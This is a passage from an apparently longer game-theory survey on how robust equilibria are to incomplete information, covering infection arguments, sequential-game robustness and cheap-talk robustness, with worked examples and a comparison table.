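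*The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) assumes that the stated payoffs are exactly right with high probability. In the remaining cases the payoffs can be anything, and the players' information about which case they are in can be correlated in any way. An equilibrium is robust if every altered game in which the remaining cases are rare enough has an equilibrium with nearly the same distribution of actions.

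### A strict equilibrium that fails

Consider this coordination game:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **B** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

(A,A) is strict, because switching to B costs a player 1, and it is therefore Harsanyi-stable. So is (B,B).

But A is risky. If the other player chooses A with probability q, A yields 9q and B yields 8q + 7(1 − q) = 7 + q. A is best only if q is at least 7/8.

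*Robustness to Incomplete Information*, a set of lecture slides by Oyama (2023), uses that risk in the following construction. A random number k takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ. One player, chosen by a fair coin, receives k, and the other receives k + 1. Each sees only his own number. A player who receives 0 has unusual payoffs that make B his best choice whatever the other does. Any other player has the payoffs in the table. With ε = 0.01, there is a 99% chance that neither player has unusual payoffs.

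A player who holds 1 knows that the other holds 0 or 2, and 0 is slightly more likely, with probability 1/(2 − ε), or about 0.503. He therefore expects the other to play B with a probability of more than one half, and since 1/8 is enough to make B his best reply, he plays B. The same reasoning applies to a player who holds 2, who knows that the other holds 1 or 3, and so on up the numbers, so everyone plays B. This reasoning is called an infection argument, because a rare type's behaviour spreads to all the others. A player who holds 100 knows that both players have ordinary payoffs, and that the other knows it too, but this chain of mutual knowledge ends after finitely many steps. The argument works however small ε is, so (A,A) fails the test.

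Infection in the other direction dies out. Suppose the rare type always plays A. A player with ordinary payoffs gives up B only if he expects A with probability at least 7/8, so each round of infection adds cases that are at most 1/7 as likely as those in the round before. The total probability of infected cases, including the rare type, is at most ε(1 + 1/7 + 1/49 + …) = 7ε/6. With ε = 0.01, there is an equilibrium in which both players choose B at least 98.8% of the time.

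Kajii and Morris prove that no information structure spreads infection further than such a chain. More generally, they let pᵢ be the lowest probability of the others playing their equilibrium actions at which player i's own is a best reply. The equilibrium passes if these probabilities add up to less than 1. The sum is 1/4 for (B,B) and 7/4 for (A,A). In almost every game with two players and two actions each, exactly one equilibrium passes. When there are two strict equilibria, it is the one that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called risk-dominant, even if the other is better for both players, as it is here.

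### What the infection needs

(A,A) fails because of three features of the test, and it would survive if any one of them were removed. First, the rare payoffs must be very different from the stated ones. If they were also close to the stated payoffs, nobody would have a reason to start playing B.

Second, a strict equilibrium can fail only if the players' information is correlated. If each player has the unusual payoffs with probability ε, independently of the other, an ordinary player expects the other to play A with probability 1 − ε, whatever he knows about himself. A is then still his best reply if ε is at most 1/8. Kajii and Morris prove that every strict equilibrium survives when information is independent.

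Third, the chain must be able to grow without limit as ε shrinks. In the coordination game, each round of infection can be at most seven times as likely as the one before, so with a fixed number of rounds, the total probability of infection goes to zero as ε does.

Even a game's only equilibrium can fail when the uncertainty is about information, although it always survives small public changes in payoffs. Suppose three players sit in a circle, and each chooses heads, tails or a safe option worth 1/4. A player who doesn't play safe wins 1 if his coin differs from the next player's, loses 1 if it matches, and gets 0 if the next player plays safe. In the only equilibrium, which is strict, everyone plays safe. But a player who is two thirds sure that the next player will show heads expects 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 from tails, which beats the safe 1/4. A rare type who always shows heads can set off a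 chain in which every player has a belief of this kind, and then nobody ever plays safe.

The equilibrium of ordinary matching pennies, by contrast, passes this test. A rare type can again set off a chain, with each player showing heads or tails depending on their information. Nobody randomizes, but as ε shrinks, the frequency of each pair of faces approaches a quarter. Harsanyi obtained the same frequencies by giving players small private tastes, whereas here nearly all players have exactly the stated payoffs.

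Kajii and Morris accept that in some circumstances people may treat the payoffs in the coordination game as known instead of reasoning through a hundred layers of knowledge, but they see no reason to presume this. A player with limited patience for such reasoning might sensibly choose the action that is safe whatever the details. Kajii and Morris also say that they don't intend the test as a new way of selecting equilibria. A prediction that fails it depends on what players know about each other's knowledge.

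### A weaker test for sequential games

*Robust equilibrium outcomes in sequential games under almost common certainty of payoffs* (Takahashi and Tercieux, 2020) requires a single combination of ordinary types to have probability close to 1. This excludes long chains of doubt, so in almost all simultaneous-move games every equilibrium survives, including (A,A).

In sequential games, a rare type can still matter because an unexpected move may reveal him. Suppose player 1 can stop, for a payoff of 2 each, or pass the move to player 2. She can then keep, for 1 each, or give, for 3 to player 1 and 0 to herself. By backward induction, she would keep, so player 1 stops. Now add a rare type of player 1 who always passes, and against whom player 2 does better by giving. If ordinary types always stopped, she would conclude from a pass that she was facing the rare type and give. But then ordinary types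 would pass too. So there is no equilibrium in which player 1 almost always stops and player 2 would almost always keep if he passed.

There is nevertheless an equilibrium in which player 1 almost always stops. The ordinary type passes with probability ε/(1 − ε), which makes a pass equally likely to come from either type. Player 2 is then indifferent, and she gives half the time. Passing is therefore worth 2 to the ordinary player 1, the same as stopping. The outcome hardly changes, even though player 2's planned behaviour changes a lot.

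Takahashi and Tercieux therefore compare only the outcomes of play. They show that almost every sequential game has at least one outcome that passes. If all players observe earlier moves, and no player gets the same payoff from two different endings, only the backward-induction outcome passes. An outcome also passes if a hyperstable component leads to it, and every outcome that passes is stable in the Kohlberg-Mertens sense.

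Kohlberg-Mertens stability is a version of the same test. It allows only rare types who are committed to a single strategy and who appear independently of each other, while ordinary players know their own payoffs. A tremble is then the chance of meeting a committed type. Allowing correlated types makes the test stricter. Suppose that in the entry game where player 1 can stay out for a payoff of 2, a third player with the same payoffs replaces him after entry. Staying out is still a stable outcome when the rare types are independent, because player 2 learns nothing about player 3 from player 1's entry. But if the rare types of players 1 and 3 always appear together, player 2 infers from entry that player 3 is committed to A. Player 2 then plays A, so an ordinary player 1 would enter too.

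### Rare types in cheap talk

Cheap talk reverses the comparison between slight and rare changes. Slight private uncertainty about the salesperson's payoffs destroys her best equilibrium, but a small chance, unrelated to the state, that she is an unusual type does not.

The full Kajii-Morris test assumes that the original game has no private information, so it doesn't directly apply to a sender and a receiver. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2025) extends the approach to games that start with private information. It considers an analyst who knows each player's beliefs only approximately and doesn't know how the players' information is correlated. Its solution concept allows players to correlate their actions, as long as no player learns anything more about the others' information from the correlation. The paper gives a sufficient condition for such an equilibrium to survive.

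### A receiver who already knows a little

Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2023), in *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, study cheap talk in which the receiver privately sees a very weak signal about the state. There are two states, and the sender's preferences do not depend on the state.

In their first example, an expert advises a policymaker. The states, 0 and 1, are equally likely. The policymaker enacts a policy only if the matching state has probability at least 0.6, and otherwise does nothing. The expert gets 3 from policy 0, 4 from policy 1 and 1 from nothing. In her best equilibrium, she always sends message 1 in state 1 and sends it two thirds of the time in state 0. After message 1, the policymaker's posterior on state 1 is 0.6, and he enacts policy 1 two thirds of the time. Message 0 reveals state 0 and leads to policy 0, so each message gives her an expected payoff of 3.

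Now suppose the policymaker also sees a signal that matches the state 51% of the time. The expert can adjust her messages so that his posterior is exactly 0.6 after message 1 and signal 0. In that case he enacts policy 1 about 35% of the time, which is worth 2.04 to her. After message 1 and signal 1 he is more confident and always enacts it. The value of message 1 now depends on the state:

| | Calculation | Value of message 1 |
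|---|---|---|
| **State 0** | 0.51 × 2.04 + 0.49 × 4 | 3.00 |
| **State 1** | 0.49 × 2.04 + 0.51 × 4 | 3.04 |

In state 0 she is indifferent between the messages and uses both, while in state 1 she strictly prefers message 1 and always sends it. The equilibrium survives, and she even gains a little from the policymaker's information.

The second example adds a policy that the policymaker prefers if state 0 has a probability of at least 0.8, and that gives the expert 0. Without a signal she can still get 3, but message 0 must no longer reveal state 0 for certain. She therefore has to send both messages in both states. Let a₀ and a₁ be her payoffs from message 0 after signals 0 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ her payoffs from message 1. She is indifferent in both states only if

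0.51a₀ + 0.49a₁ = 0.51b₀ + 0.49b₁

0.49a₀ + 0.51a₁ = 0.49b₀ + 0.51b₁.

The only solution is a₀ = b₀ and a₁ = b₁, so the two messages must give her the same payoff after each signal. Since message 0 can never give her more than 3, she can average 3 only if she gets 3 in all four cases. But after message 1 she gets 3 only if the policymaker's posterior is exactly 0.6, which can happen after only one of the two signals.

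Another informative equilibrium does exist:

| | Signal 0 | Signal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Message 0** | Posterior 0.2; policy 0 a third of the time, otherwise the new policy: 1 | Policy 0: 3 |
| **Message 1** | Nothing: 1 | Posterior 0.6; policy 1 two thirds of the time, otherwise nothing: 3 |

If the two signals are equally common, the expert's average payoff is 2, however weak the signal. Otherwise it can be lower. If signal 0 is far more common than signal 1, her average is close to 1, her payoff without talking. A sender who could commit to a rule for sending messages would lose almost nothing from having such a weak signal.

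Arieli and colleagues prove that the sender's best payoff survives every vanishing signal if and only if she can get it without talking or her best equilibrium fully reveals one state with positive probability. They assume that the sender values each action differently and that the receiver has a single best action under the prior.

The salesperson's best equilibrium survives, because message 1 reveals state 1. In the game with a no-returns version of product 1, the equilibrium with her best payoff, 2, does not survive. She sends both messages in both states in that equilibrium. After message 2, one of the customer's two signals must leave him strictly preferring either to buy nothing, which gives her 0, or to buy product 2, which gives her 3. Message 1 leaves his posterior near 1/8, so it can give her neither payoff. The only informative equilibrium that survives in that game gives her 1,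 and it is also the only O-stable one. This agreement makes sense because the customer's signal makes the value of each message depend slightly on the state, much as a small state-dependent payoff would.

### Uncertainty about the receiver's prior

The sender may also not know the receiver's prior. Diehl and Kuzmics remark that, in the model where the receiver's action is his estimate of the state, the usual argument for an informative equilibrium still applies if both players know what the sender believes about that prior. The sender averages over the receiver's possible replies, as if she faced a single average receiver.

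The salesperson example works the same way. Suppose the customer's prior on state 2 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.49 and 0.51 and, unlike the policymaker's signal, is unrelated to the state. The salesperson uses her messages as in her best equilibrium. After message 2, a customer whose prior is above 1/2 has a posterior above 3/4 and buys product 2, while one whose prior is below 1/2 buys nothing. Message 2 is therefore still worth 1 to her, and no customer has to randomize. She expects the same replies in both states.

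The outcome is different if only the sender knows what she believes about the receiver's prior. Suppose she thinks that a fraction g of customers have a prior above 1/2, and the customer knows only that g is somewhere around one half. Message 2 is then worth 2g to her, so she always sends it if g is above 1/2 and never does if g is below. Her message depends only on her opinion of customers, so it reveals nothing about the products. Diehl and Kuzmics point out that the argument of their theorem carries over to private beliefs of this kind, so communication fails even when the sender's tastes are public knowledge.

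### Several senders with noisy observations

If several experts observe the same state, the receiver can compare their reports. In Crawford and Sobel's setting, where each sender wants an action somewhat above or below the receiver's ideal, this can make full revelation an equilibrium if the senders' biases are small enough. The receiver deters lying by threatening to take an action that everyone dislikes if the reports disagree.

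The threat makes less sense if experts can disagree by accident. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu 2017) requires each player's strategy to remain nearly optimal when the senders observe the state with a little noise. One equilibrium that fails this test has two senders, who can each send x or y, and a state between 0 and 1. When the state is just below 0.51, sender 1 sends x and sender 2 sends y. For almost every state above 0.51, they do the reverse. If the state is near 0.51 and the senders observe it on opposite sides of that boundary, both send x or both send y. The receiver then chooses 0.005 or 0.095, as if the state were close to 0.

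In almost all such games, the equilibria that pass divide the states into intervals, and only one sender's message changes at each boundary. Full revelation is impossible, however large the range of states. In the standard example with a uniform prior and quadratic losses, adding a second sender doesn't help the receiver if that sender is biased in the same direction as the first and at least as strongly. When the range of states is large, the best pair is the least biased sender on each side.

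These senders care about the state, so the result doesn't settle whether several senders with transparent preferences could inform a receiver.

### The tests compared

The last column of this table concerns a single sender with transparent preferences, except in the last row.

| What the test changes | Who knows the change | Does informative talk survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies, through trembles | Both players know the probabilities of mistakes | Yes, almost all of it |
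| Sender's payoffs, in every direction | Both players | With two states, only if the sender gets no more than from babbling |
| Sender's payoffs, in an open set of directions (O-stability) | Both players | Yes, if the communication graph has no cycle |
| Sender's payoffs, by any small private disturbance | Only the sender | No |
| Sender's payoffs, by private disturbances from an open set | Only the sender | Yes, if the communication graph has no cycle |
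| Sender's payoffs, in rare cases unrelated to the state | Only the sender | Yes, if the ordinary type is likely enough |
| Payoffs in rare cases, with information correlated in any way | Each player knows only his own information | The test doesn't cover games that start with private information |
| Receiver's information about the state | Only the receiver | With two states, the sender's best payoff survives if she can get it by babbling or by sometimes revealing one state fully |
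| Receiver's prior, unrelated to the state | Only the receiver | Yes |
| Sender's belief about the receiver's prior | Only the sender | No |
| Several senders' observations | Each sender knows only his own observation | Partly, for senders who care about the state |
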